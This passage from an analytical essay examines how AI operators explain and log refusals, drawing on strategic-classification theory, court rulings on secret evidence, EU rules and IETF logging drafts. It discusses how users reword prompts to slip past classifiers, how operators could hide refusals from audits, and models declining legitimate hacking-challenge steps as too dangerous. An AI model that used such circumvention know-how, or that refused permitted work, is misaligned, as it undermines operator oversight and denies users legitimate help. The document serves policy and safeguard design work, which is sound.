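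The errors arise because a bank that expects gaming raises its approval threshold, so qualified applicants also have to adjust their applications. If they don't know the threshold, many adjust in the wrong direction or not far enough. When applicants had little to learn from, roughly half of the qualified ones lost approvals they would have received under a public rule. One applicant in the study would have got a loan on her true details, but she changed her application because almost all of her contacts had failed to get one, and she lost the loan. The virology laboratory could make a similar mistake by cutting the background section that made its draft look like ordinary research.

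Hiding a rule can help or hurt the decision-maker, according to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025). Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, modeled a long series of decisions in which people see only past rules and respond to a weighted average of them. If each older rule gets γ times the weight of the next newer one, hiding the current rule can multiply the decision-maker's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ) in the worst case, or tenfold when γ is 0.9. (In other cases the multiplier depends on how many different starting points people can disguise as the same one.) Delayed release could create a similar problem, because users who read the wording of a retired rule may tailor honest requests to a policy that no longer applies. The operator should therefore at least say what has replaced it.

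The closest theoretical match to a refusal category is in *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024), where the decision-maker can announce a set of possible rules that must include the real one. A label like "bio" does roughly the same thing, narrowing the possibilities to the biology rules without identifying which one applies.

An example from Cohen and colleagues shows why a partial answer can work better than a complete one. Two thirds of applicants are qualified. Approval is worth 1 to every applicant, and an unqualified applicant loses 0.75 by imitating a qualified one. If the rule is public, unqualified applicants gain by imitating, and the decision-maker is right only about the qualified two thirds. If applicants know only that the rule is one of two equally likely rules that favor opposite profiles, imitation no longer improves an unqualified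 applicant's chances, so nobody imitates and the decision-maker is right about everyone. Cohen and colleagues also show that choosing the best set of possible rules to announce is computationally intractable in general, though simple cases have neat solutions.

These models fit AI refusals imperfectly. The applicant in the example can't try both profiles to see which one works, but a chatbot user can. The models also mostly treat wrongly approving an applicant and wrongly rejecting one as equal mistakes, while an AI operator may accept many wrongful refusals to stop one dangerous answer. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) notes that strategic applicants aren't pure adversaries, because their interests partly align with the decision-maker's. The theory therefore applies better to honest users than to determined attackers. It gives good grounds to think that secrecy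 harms honest users to some degree, but only weak grounds to think that openness would be safe.

### When gaming justifies secrecy

Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that governments and companies cite the threat of gaming far too readily. In their account, disclosure leads to harmful gaming only if four conditions hold:

- The decision relies on a proxy that is loosely tied to what the decision-maker cares about.
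- People can change the features that the disclosure reveals.
- Changing them is worth the cost.
- The change improves the result without making the person more deserving of it.

Many decisions fail this test. A short applicant who learns that an employer prefers tall shelf-stackers can't grow taller, but can point out that the lower shelves need stocking too. A borrower who learns that late payments count against them and starts paying on time has become a better risk.

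AI refusals often meet all four conditions. The wording of a request is a loose proxy for danger, as the biosecurity test described earlier showed. Anyone can change the wording in seconds, often without changing what the answer could be used for. Cofone and Strandburg thought the complexity of machine-learning models made gaming somewhat harder, since an applicant might have to coordinate changes to many features of their life. Complexity is less of an obstacle with text, because one rewrite changes many features at once.

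The fourth condition still separates some reasons from others. Stating the rule mostly encourages compliance. If the laboratory reads it and deletes its detailed culture conditions, the remaining request is safer. But stating which words set off the classifier mostly encourages disguise, since the laboratory can swap them for synonyms and leave the request as dangerous as before (in this case, hardly at all). Cofone and Strandburg recommend a similar split, noting that banks disclose the factors in a credit decision without the exact weights. For refusals, this would mean publishing the rules and withholding scores and trigger words.

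Cofone and Strandburg also warn that decision-makers have a motive to exaggerate the risk of gaming, because secrecy can hide bias or a cheap, badly chosen proxy. Where gaming is a real threat, they would often prefer a better proxy to secrecy. An employer that screens programmers by their magazine subscriptions could switch to grades in programming courses, which are harder to fake and more informative. An AI operator could similarly improve its classifier or verify that a customer claiming to be a laboratory is one.

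### What withholding buys

Withholding a detailed reason means an attacker needs more attempts to find a wording that works, but it doesn't make finding one impossible. If an attacker would need 1,000 attempts with bare refusals and 100 with detailed reasons, withholding the reasons increases the number of attempts tenfold. Anthropic treats this kind of delay as valuable, since its draft scale for jailbreak severity gives a lower score to jailbreaks that require skilled prompting and many retries.

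How much the factor matters depends on the conditions under which attempts are made. The extra 900 attempts are a small obstacle if they are free and nobody is watching, but a serious one if each attempt costs money, uses up an allowance and adds to a trail that an investigator might follow. Keeping reasons secret therefore works best alongside fees, usage limits and monitoring, which would be useful even if the reasons were disclosed.

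When Anthropic's classifiers refuse a request before the model has written anything, Anthropic charges the developer if the refusal category is "bio", "frontier_llm" or "reasoning_extraction", but not if it is "cyber", "general_harms" or missing. Anthropic says the charge is meant "to disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale". It limits the charge to categories where, as of September 2026, it measured few false positives. If a classifier stops an answer partway through, the developer pays for the input and the text already produced, whatever the category.

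Charging for refused requests makes every failed attempt cost money without revealing anything about the classifier. But with no output to bill, the charge depends on the length of the input, so a laboratory that pastes in a 15,000-token draft (a token is a word or part of one) would pay more than 37 times as much as someone sending a 400-token probe. Anthropic's measurements may also not count the laboratory's refusal as a false positive, since the company deliberately restricts some virology. Nor does a low number of mistaken refusals imply a low error rate, because a category with few refusals can have few mistakes even if a large share of its refusals are wrong. I expect a fairer version would refund the charge after a successful appeal, which would also give the operator a small financial reason to check its refusals.

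Anthropic also counts refused requests in every category against a developer's rate limits. Because these limits restrict the number of attempts, an operator can tighten them to compensate for disclosing more. By Kaneko and Baldwin's rough proportion, an operator that doubles the useful information in its reasons could offset this by halving the number of refusals it allows in a given period. Few honest users would notice a cap of, say, 20 refusals a day.

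Oksuz and colleagues note that attackers can get around this by spreading their queries over many identities, and that an efficient attack may need so few queries that it looks like normal use. Richer explanations make the problem worse because each query reveals more. Charging for queries works somewhat better, since splitting them among accounts doesn't lower the total bill.

An operator can also look for patterns across requests that no single request reveals. Anthropic says that some of its defenses analyze misuse after the fact. In September, The National (2026) quoted the company as saying that it was banning accounts linked to one "cluster of activity" and using what it had learned to build new safeguards. Linking accounts addresses the main weakness of rate limits, but it requires the operator to keep records of requests for some time.

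A detector also has to tolerate honest users who keep trying. Anthropic advises people to edit a flagged message and try again, so a laboratory that rewords its methods section four times is following that advice. Treating every reworded request as an attack would punish users who are guessing because the reason they got was vague. Clearer reasons might make detection easier, because an honest user who knows the rule can comply or appeal after one or two tries, and people still rewording after fifty would stand out more.

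## How do courts, banks and platforms handle reasons they cannot fully disclose?

An honest chatbot user who gets a vague reason for a refusal mostly loses time. In a terrorism case, a blocked bank payment or a social media ban, people may lose their liberty, savings or livelihood for a reason they can't see. Courts and lawmakers have therefore had to decide how little an authority or company may tell the person affected. Most require some minimum disclosure regardless of the need for secrecy, although banks tell their customers almost nothing.

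### Closed hearings and the gist

In some British cases, a closed material procedure lets the government rely on secret evidence without showing it to the other party, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice Review* (2021) explains. The judge and the government's lawyers see everything, while the excluded person and their own lawyers see only the open part of the case. A special advocate, a security-cleared barrister, represents the person's interests in the closed part.

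The Court of Appeal described the role of special advocates in a 2009 case, *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AHK and Others*. They look for missing documents, test the government's evidence and consider whether the excluded person should get a summary. They can also take instructions from that person, "but only before the special advocate sees any of the closed material".

The restriction exists because a question can reveal secret evidence. If an advocate came out of a closed hearing and asked where the client was on the evening of May 4, the client would learn which evening interested the government. But the client may be the only person who knows of an alibi. Special advocates have complained for years that they have to guess what the client would say. They can ask the court for permission to communicate, but the government gets notice of the request, so they rarely try. An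 advocate for the virology laboratory would have the same problem. After seeing that a paragraph on culture conditions caused the block, the advocate couldn't ask the laboratory whether those conditions came from a textbook.

In *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights ruled on Britain's detention without trial of foreign nationals suspected of terrorism. It held that a special advocate could do little for detainees who didn't know enough about the allegations to give effective instructions. Some detainees did know enough, because the government had told them of meetings with named suspects at particular times and places. Others knew only that the government considered them members of named extremist groups, which the court found too general. The court also ruled for two men accused of raising money for terrorism, because the open evidence covered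 the money but not its link to terrorism.

Four months later, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this standard in AF (No 3), a case about control orders. Control orders imposed restrictions such as curfews on terrorism suspects without a trial. All nine judges followed the European court, according to UKSC Blog's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF and others*. The suspect must therefore receive a gist, a summary of the withheld reasons detailed enough for them to answer. The government can still keep its sources and much of its evidence secret. If even a gist would reveal too much, the government must stop relying on the material, which may mean giving up the order.

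In February 2010, a special advocate told a parliamentary committee that the government had abandoned two of the three control orders in AF (No 3) and was still defending the third, according to evidence reproduced in Worthington's *Control Orders*. Three orders are too few to show how often a gist requirement defeats a case, but the requirement plainly had consequences for the party keeping the secret.

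The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar rule for border decisions. Britain refused entry to a man known as ZZ in 2006, and a specialist tribunal dismissed his appeal in two judgments, one closed and one open. According to *Case C-300/11 ZZ v Secretary of State* (2013), the tribunal gave exhaustive grounds in the closed judgment, but in the open one it told him only that it was satisfied, for reasons in the closed one, that he had been involved with an Algerian armed group and in terrorist activities in 1995 and 1996. The EU court held in *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013) that he had to be told the essence of the grounds in any event. When the case returned to Britain, according to WLR Daily's *ZZ (France) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (No 2)* (2014), the Court of Appeal explained that the need to protect evidence could affect how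 the authorities told him the essence, but not whether they did. For an AI refusal, the ground would be roughly the rule, and the evidence would be the trigger words and the score.

The British gist rule has limits. In 2011 the Supreme Court heard a discrimination claim by an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance. Employment Cases Update's *Home Office v Tariq* reports that the court upheld the closed procedure and rejected an absolute right to a gist. The officer's job was at stake, while the people in the earlier cases had lost all or much of their liberty.

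A gist also doesn't ensure that the special advocate can work properly. In 2021, 33 special advocates made a joint submission to an official review of closed procedures, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021). The government's submission to that review was still unpublished in December. By 2024 one advocate had decided to take no new appointments, citing poor support and the government's failure to commit to the review's recommendations. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024) reported that pay rates hadn't changed since 2001. The government maintains that the procedure properly balances open justice against national security.

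A chatbot user can reword a prompt and resubmit it to see whether the response changes, but a terrorism suspect can't test a court this way. The secrets also differ, because the government in a closed hearing is hiding facts about the suspect and how it learned them, while the operator is hiding which paragraph of the laboratory's own methods section mattered. A reviewer could therefore ask the laboratory about every paragraph without revealing which one it was. The conversation would be longer, but this would avoid some of the trouble special advocates have.

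### A credit score and a trade secret

An Austrian woman, known in court as CK, couldn't get a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had judged her unable to pay, using an automated assessment. When she asked for an explanation, the company told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and gave her a score suggesting her credit was very good. It argued that anything further was a trade secret.

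*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, recognized "a genuine right to an explanation" under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. The company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied, clearly enough for the woman whose credit it assessed to understand which of her personal data it had used. The main purpose was to let her contest the decision. A mathematical formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This approach suits credit decisions better than AI refusals, where telling users which changes would have altered the result could give them a jailbreak.

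A company that claims a trade secret has to give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person may see. This resembles escrow, except that the authority or court holding the information also decides what to disclose. The EU court also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would expose a trade secret.

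CK's case shows why someone outside the company should see the full record. The explanation she received contradicted the assessment that had lost her the contract, and she couldn't tell why from the explanation alone. An AI operator could likewise give a user a reason that has little to do with the score that caused the block.

An Austrian court ruled for CK in October 2019, but the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. The EU court did not answer the resulting questions until more than five years after the 2019 ruling, and it left the details to the court in Vienna. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts more disputes about when and how companies should consult the authorities, and more work for the authorities.

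Most AI refusals probably fall outside this right, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The laboratory's case doesn't fit because the laboratory is an organization and its draft is about viruses. An automated account ban would come closer, especially for somebody whose work depends on the account. A refusal might also come closer if it depended on the "account trust signals" that Anthropic says it is working on, because the decision would then rest partly on data about the user.

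### Banks that say nothing

US law forbids banks from telling anyone involved in a transaction that they have reported it as suspicious. In Britain, the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 makes it a crime for bank staff to reveal such a report if doing so is likely to prejudice an investigation. A British bank that suspects money laundering can ask the National Crime Agency for consent before making a payment. The agency has seven working days to refuse, and a refusal starts a 31-day freeze, which a court can extend. The customer may see only a stalled payment and hear from a call center that the bank is carrying out checks.

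Customers complain when they lose access to their money without an explanation. In Shah v HSBC, a customer claimed losses of more than $300 million after the bank delayed several of his transfers. He said that Zimbabwe's authorities had become suspicious and seized his investments because he couldn't explain the delay. In 2010 the Court of Appeal let the case go to trial, so the bank had to show that its staff had really been suspicious. The bank won in 2012, when the judge held that its contract with the customer allowed it to delay the payments and withhold its reasons. A judge did review the bank's suspicion, but only after years of expensive litigation.

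The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against British financial firms, offers a cheaper review. It can accept a bank's evidence in confidence and give the customer only an edited version, a summary or a description. The ombudsman can decide whether the bank acted fairly, but a customer who loses may have to accept, without seeing the decisive evidence in full, that it exists and is persuasive. Newer rules have raised the minimum notice and explanation that ordinary customers receive when their accounts are closed. For contracts made since late April 2026, British payment firms generally have to give 90 days' notice and a specific explanation, with exceptions that include suspected serious crime.

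It is hard to say how well the secrecy works. Agencies publish the number of reports they receive but don't routinely publish how many innocent customers those reports harmed. Customers can't supply that number because they don't know whether a report caused their problem.

A bank keeps quiet so that a suspect doesn't move money or destroy evidence while the police investigate. An AI operator usually has no investigation to protect, and it can't hide the refusal itself without doing something like Anthropic's original safeguard on Fable 5. Silence can also reveal the reason. A customer whose payment stalls for a week without explanation may well guess that the bank has reported it. Similarly, if an AI operator explained every refusal except those under one secret rule, a missing explanation would point to that rule.

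### Reasons and disputes under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers decisions made in numbers closer to those of AI refusals. Article 17 requires a hosting service, meaning one that stores users' content, to send a user a statement of reasons when it restricts something they posted. The statement must include the type of restriction, the grounds, and the facts and circumstances, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. It must also include information on any use of automated means, according to the article's text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. In a complaint about YouTube, GFF, a German civil-rights group, argues that the reasons must also fit the particular case and state which aspect of the content is in dispute. Platforms don't have to send a statement when they restrict deceptive high-volume commercial content, such as spam.

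A user who disagrees with a decision can complain to the platform and take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body, usually for free. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that by February 2026 users had contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems, and platforms had reversed nearly 50 million of them, or about 30%. This rate covers only contested decisions, so the error rate for all decisions could be much lower.

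The out-of-court bodies handle far fewer cases. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026, when the center received more than 24,000 disputes, about half of them within its scope. It reviewed the content in 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 59% of them. In another 7,378 cases, or 72% of its decisions, the platform didn't send the content and the center ruled for the user by default. If those defaults are counted as ordinary wins, users won 88% of the time.

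Disputes over account suspensions went worst: users sent more than 5,000 eligible ones, but the center received enough material to review fewer than 150. Some platforms said they couldn't find the content that had led to the suspension, or sent the user's profile description instead. YouTube had earlier argued that the center lacked the privacy safeguards needed to receive user data, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. YouTube has since sent the center its first few items. An AI appeal would fail in the same way if the operator couldn't retrieve the refused request or wouldn't share it.

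Winning a dispute may not change much for a user, because the decisions aren't binding. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report figures from User Rights, a German dispute body where two of them work. Platforms ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended in 64.9% of cases, but the rate was close to 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. In 66% of the cases where platforms should have supplied restricted content for review, User Rights had to decide with information missing.

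The default ruling doesn't transfer well to AI. Restoring a harmless photograph because Facebook missed a deadline does little damage, but an AI operator couldn't safely provide weapon-making instructions because it missed one. A late operator could instead owe the user a refund or a fresh review by somebody else. Appeals Centre Europe also judges platforms mainly by their own policies, taking account of the human rights standards in them. If the laboratory's operator deliberately restricts virology, a similar body might find that the operator applied its policy correctly, without addressing the laboratory's real objection.

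### How far the act reaches chatbots

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It is the first generative AI service in the act's strictest tier, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports that ChatGPT's search feature had an average of about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 30, which is more than four times the 45 million threshold.

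The extra duties concern the service as a whole. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* explains that OpenAI has to assess and reduce systemic risks, undergo annual independent audits and give data to regulators. Vetted researchers can also request data. The risks include harm to fundamental rights, so an auditor could reasonably examine whether ChatGPT refuses too many legitimate requests. But the designation doesn't entitle a refused user to a reason. Article 17 applies to hosting services, and the rights to complain and go to a dispute body apply to online platforms, which are hosting services that spread users' content to the public.

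It is unclear whether a chat counts as hosting under the DSA. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, accept that ChatGPT's answers don't count, because the model supplies them rather than the user. They argue that prompts do, since users expect to return to old conversations and so implicitly ask OpenAI to store them. Prompts aren't normally public, so this alone wouldn't make ChatGPT a platform. Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users configure and can share publicly, come closer to being one. Joan Barata, a legal scholar quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, doubted that ChatGPT fits any of the DSA's main categories.

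ChatGPT's DSA designation may not settle the question. Vermeulen and Lemoine write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that the Commission doesn't appear to have separated ChatGPT's functions. They think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. When The Next Web covered the designation, the Commission hadn't published the full decision, so the scope of OpenAI's obligations was uncertain.

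If prompts count as hosted content, a user could argue that refusing one suspends part of the service because of something the user provided, which would require a statement of reasons. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* gives this argument a little support, because it classifies warnings to users as suspensions of the service, and a refusal withholds more than a warning does. But the letter says only that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions". OpenAI's *Transparency & Content Moderation* lists account restrictions, warnings and limits on sharing among its enforcement actions, but not refused prompts. A European user whom OpenAI bans from ChatGPT therefore probably has clearer rights than one whose prompt it refuses.

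In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Moderation cannot be appealed, is this an OpenAI trick?*, a user described requesting a studio photograph of a woman wrapped in transparent plastic film. The system rejected the request with the label "sexual" and a request ID, and told the user to contact the help site about any error. The user said the request involved no nudity and reported finding no way to appeal on the help site.

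### Would one word be enough?

The virology laboratory's label can be compared with what each of these systems guarantees. Most of the rules don't legally cover its refusal, so the comparison is only about how much information they would require:

| Precedent | Minimum for the affected person | What the label "bio" leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A v United Kingdom and AF (No 3) | Enough about the allegations to give effective instructions | What in the draft seemed dangerous |
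| ZZ | The essence of the grounds | The rule behind the label |
| Dun & Bradstreet Austria | The procedure and principles applied to their personal data | How the classifier reached its decision |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | The grounds, the facts and any use of automated means | All three, except the broad policy area |
| Bank reports | Nothing about the report | Nothing |

A one-word reason for an AI refusal, such as "bio", is more than a bank would usually give but would be inadequate almost everywhere else. It resembles the allegation that a detainee belonged to a named extremist group, because it identifies the kind of suspicion without giving any fact to dispute. A laboratory given this reason could only answer that its work is safe.

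A single sentence would do much better: "An automated filter blocked this request under our rule on detailed laboratory methods for growing human viruses." The laboratory could then reply that the viruses cause only colds, that the methods are already published, or that the rule is too broad. This explanation would probably satisfy the standard in ZZ, but it might not satisfy AF (No 3), or Article 17 as GFF reads it, because the laboratory still wouldn't know which passage caused the block. However, identifying the passage would start to reveal what triggers the filter.

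The stakes also matter. The gist requirement grew out of detention and control orders, and the Supreme Court accepted less disclosure in an employment case. A user who can rephrase a question, or who gets a decent answer from a fallback model, has lost little. But CK's right to an explanation arose from a €10 phone contract. A reasonable compromise might be to show the label at once and give the rule on request, or perhaps automatically when repeated refusals put an account at risk. For the occasional rule that names a little-known hazard, an operator would need vaguer wording, such as "laboratory methods for a restricted agent".

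## What must be logged for a refusal to be reviewable?

Once the virology laboratory knows which rule blocked its draft, it can reply that the viruses cause only colds. A reviewer can't weigh that reply without knowing what the laboratory sent, which part of the system refused it and on what grounds. Often the only evidence is what the operator logged at the time. The log has to make it hard for the operator to drop a refusal unnoticed and include enough detail for somebody to judge the refusal. The draft logging standard mentioned earlier meets the first requirement fairly well but mostly doesn't address the second.

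### One request, one outcome

Kamimura published the latest version of that standard on October 24, 2026, as an individual draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and submission doesn't imply the IETF's endorsement. Kamimura was responding to an incident in January 2026, when the chatbot Grok generated millions of harmful images while its provider said its moderation systems were working. Outsiders could not check whether Grok was refusing anything.

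Under the draft, an AI system creates a record called an ATTEMPT when a request arrives, before any safety check begins. The record contains an ID, the time, the system's identifier, the type of input and a hash of the prompt. When the system has dealt with the request, it creates exactly one outcome record, which repeats the ATTEMPT's ID:

- DENY, if the system refused
- GENERATE, if it produced the content
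- ERROR, if it failed for a technical reason

The system signs each record and sends it to a transparency service, which runs a log that accepts new entries but no edits. The service returns a receipt proving that the record is in the log.

The timing of the ATTEMPT matters because an operator that logged requests only after checking them could leave out the embarrassing ones. If the operator logs the ATTEMPT before the check, omitting the outcome leaves a visible gap. Kamimura claimed in the previous version that this "prevents" selective logging, but in the current one claims only that it makes some of it detectable.

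An auditor finds the gaps with the completeness invariant, the rule that every logged request must have exactly one logged outcome. In totals:

ATTEMPTs = DENYs + GENERATEs + ERRORs

Suppose an operator's log for one morning holds 1,000 ATTEMPTs, 940 GENERATEs, 50 DENYs and 8 ERRORs. The outcomes add up to 998, so 2 requests have no logged outcome. They may still be waiting for a human reviewer, the logging software may have crashed, or somebody may have removed the outcomes. The draft asks operators to document how long an outcome can take, so the auditor can wait that long and count again. Even if both missing outcomes were refusals, the refusal rate would be only 5.2% instead of 5.0%.

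To check that the log is complete, the auditor has to pair records by ID as well as compare totals. The totals would still match if one request had two outcomes and another had none. An outcome without an ATTEMPT points to a logging failure or a fabricated record. The transparency service doesn't make these checks, so the invariant provides no protection unless an auditor tests it.

### What the count misses

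If a system never creates an ATTEMPT, there is nothing to count. Kamimura suggests that secure hardware could help by attesting to which software is running, but concedes that this wouldn't establish that the system logged every request. Users can help more with refusals than with most hidden events because they know they sent a request. If the operator had to return a receipt with every refusal, a laboratory that received a refusal without one would know something was wrong. It would still need proof of the refusal, such as a response signed by the operator, because anybody can fake a screenshot.

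An operator can also delete a request together with its outcome. If it deletes 20 refusals and their ATTEMPTs from the morning's records, 980 ATTEMPTs remain, with 940 GENERATEs, 30 DENYs and 8 ERRORs. The same 2 requests are unexplained, but the apparent refusal rate falls from 5.0% to 3.1%. The auditor can catch this only by comparing the records with an independent commitment to the whole set. Here, the transparency service's log would contain 1,998 entries, but the operator could produce only 1,958.

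That comparison fails if the transparency service colludes with the operator, for example by showing auditors one version of the log and users another. Kamimura's draft doesn't protect against this, but it lists some precautions against a dishonest service. Auditors can compare the signed log summaries they each received, and operators can register records with several services or publish fingerprints of them in a public ledger. Each precaution increases the number of parties who would have to collude.

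For AI refusals, though, the more likely failure is a complete log with the wrong labels. A classifier block is easy to record as a DENY, but when a model writes its own refusal, a simple logger would record a GENERATE because the system produced text. The totals would still balance. If 30 of the morning's 940 GENERATEs were really explanations of why the model wouldn't help, the true refusal rate would be 8%.

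*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) shows how easily a logger can miss such refusals. The researchers were investigating why models had done unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking challenges, and in some transcripts the model declined key steps as too dangerous. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few cases, but reading the transcripts showed that the search was inadequate, because models refused in varied language, especially across generations, and sometimes used none of the obvious words. Searching for "sorry" would work particularly badly now that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models rarely apologize. An operator would need a second model to label the outcomes, and some of its labels would be wrong.

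Some events don't fit the draft's labels. The draft has no outcome for a fallback, though an operator could log two ATTEMPTs, one for each model, and connect them with the optional session ID. Claude Fable 5's original hidden safeguard would have been harder to see in a log. Its weakened answers were generated content, so a log that satisfied the invariant could have recorded all of them as GENERATEs.

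Kamimura knows of no outside implementation of the draft. The VeritasChain Standards Organization, which Kamimura represents, has published a proof of concept, but nobody has assessed it against the draft's record formats. No regulator, court or auditor has accepted a package of these records as evidence. The design is easy to try, but only arguments so far support the claim that it can resist a careless or dishonest operator.

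### What an appellant can do with a hash

The draft forbids storing the original prompt, so that the audit log doesn't become a collection of harmful material. It makes the refusal category, the score and the written reason optional, and it advises against quoting the prompt in the reason. In Kamimura's example of a DENY, the reason is "Content policy violation detected". A valid DENY could contain only its type, its ID, the time, the system's identifier and the ATTEMPT's ID.

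Such a record is evidence that the system logged a refusal at a certain time, but not that the refusal was right, as Kamimura acknowledges. With only these records, a reviewer could count refusals but couldn't decide an appeal.

The log doesn't contain the refused text, but the laboratory can supply it because it still has its draft. The reviewer hashes the draft and compares the result with the hash in the ATTEMPT. A match shows that this is the text the system refused and that neither the laboratory nor the operator has swapped it for another. This is useful because some platforms in the European disputes described earlier couldn't find the content that had led to a suspension.

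The hashes match only if the text is identical, so they will differ completely if the laboratory has corrected even one typo since the refusal. The system may also have read text that the laboratory never saw, such as a writing assistant's hidden instructions, stored memory or a web page. The draft doesn't define which of these belong to the "prompt content" that the system hashes. A practical version would hash the user's message, each attachment and the hidden material separately, and let the user download an exact copy of the message and attachments it hashed.

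Someone who can read the log could guess a colleague's short question and check the guess against the plain hash. Kamimura recommends access controls, rate limits and deleting old records, but a commitment would protect short questions better. The operator could give the user the commitment's secret value with the refusal, and the user could reveal it when appealing.

### The fields of a full reason record

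Kamimura's format lets operators add their own fields. A reviewer of the laboratory's refusal would want considerably more than the standard fields, as this table shows. The laboratory's entries are again invented.

| Field | Entry for the laboratory | Nearest field in Kamimura's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The message and the attached draft, exactly as the classifier read them, with any hidden instructions, memory or search results | Hash of the prompt |
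| Deciding component | The input classifier, before the model wrote anything | None |
| Rule | "Detailed laboratory methods for growing human viruses", in that day's wording | Optional policy ID |
| Trigger | The paragraph on culture conditions, with the method used to identify it | None |
| Scores | 0.81 for biology, and the score from every other classifier that ran | One optional score |
| Threshold | 0.70 | None |
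| Versions | The exact classifier, model and settings | Optional model ID |
| Account signals | None used | None |
| Withheld output | None | None |
| Stated reasoning | None | Optional written reason |
| Message to the user | "Bio" and one sentence of boilerplate | None |
| Human involvement | None | Optional yes-or-no field |

The request is the most important field to log, because a reviewer who has its text and knows some virology could decide the appeal without the other fields. The other fields help the reviewer determine whether the rule or the classifier was at fault, and which version of the classifier the operator needs to fix.

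Entries like "none used" are worth logging because, if the record omits account signals, a reviewer can't tell whether the operator ignored the laboratory's account history or used it without logging it. The other classifiers' scores are also worth logging. If a cybersecurity classifier also scored the draft above its own threshold, overturning the biology refusal would still leave the draft blocked.

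The record should also include the message the user saw. A reviewer who sees it beside the score can spot a contradiction like the one in the Austrian credit case.

Two of the fields need interpretation. The rule has to be inferred from the classifier's score, and finding the trigger takes further tests. An operator could wait to run those tests until a user appeals, provided it has kept the request and the classifier. The record should show whether a person, a program or another model filled in these two fields, because a reviewer would otherwise mistake an inference for a measurement.

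The full record can't go into Kamimura's log because of the ban on storing prompts. The operator could encrypt the record, keep it elsewhere, and put a commitment to it in an added field of the DENY. The log would then prove when the record existed and that nobody had altered it since. Who holds the decryption key is a separate choice.

The operator has to keep the encrypted copy at least as long as a user can appeal. Kamimura suggests keeping log events for at least six months where logging is voluntary, two years where regulations require records, and five years where the operator wants the most accountability. The operator also has to keep its retired classifiers as long as the records, or nobody will be able to reproduce the recorded scores.

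Unequal treatment would be hard to examine if an operator kept full records only for refusals. To find out why Fable 5 refused only one of the three Marfan cases, a reviewer would also need the records of the two it answered. Keeping full records of every request would take more space, since only 50 of the 1,000 requests in the example were refused. An operator could instead keep full records of all refusals, a small random share of answered requests, and the answered requests that scored just below the threshold.

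### Recording test refusals instead

An operator can avoid storing real prompts by recording how its system handles tests. *Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026), another individual IETF draft, takes this approach for systems that govern AI agents. The operator runs a published set of attacks, such as an attempt to amend the system's rules illegally, against fresh copies of its system. It then signs a document that describes each attack in plain language and lists the rule that should stop it, the system's refusal message and every event the system recorded during the attempt.

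The refusal message must be the same one that an ordinary caller would receive, so publishing it reveals no refusal reason that attackers couldn't have obtained by trying the attack themselves. Anyone with the operator's public key can check that the list of events is genuine and doesn't contain the event that a successful attack would have produced. If an attack gets through, the document must record an "unexpected pass", and it remains valid as an accurate record of a failed test.

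A dishonest operator might record one good run and keep republishing it. Sabey addresses this by generating each run's identifiers, and the order of some steps, from a fresh random value that appears in the document, so old events won't match a new value. However, the operator still runs its own tests, and the current format doesn't prove that it tested the version its customers use.

These documents wouldn't help the laboratory with its appeal, because they contain no record of its request. They also test whether the system refuses what it should, while the laboratory's complaint is that the system refused something it should have answered. An operator could adapt the method by adding harmless requests, such as paragraphs from published virology papers, and reporting which ones its system blocked. That would produce public evidence about false positives without exposing any user's draft.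 The operator could train its classifier to pass the published examples, so someone else would have to keep adding new ones.

### Is the logged reason the real cause?

An operator can keep an intact record of the wrong reason for a refusal. How much this matters depends on whether a classifier or the model refused.

When a classifier blocks a request, the score and the threshold directly cause the refusal. If the score is 0.81 and the threshold is 0.70, the operator's software stops the request because the score is higher. The log may contain the wrong score, but the score itself can't be an explanation invented after the refusal. The rule and the trigger are less certain, because they are somebody's interpretation of why the score was high.

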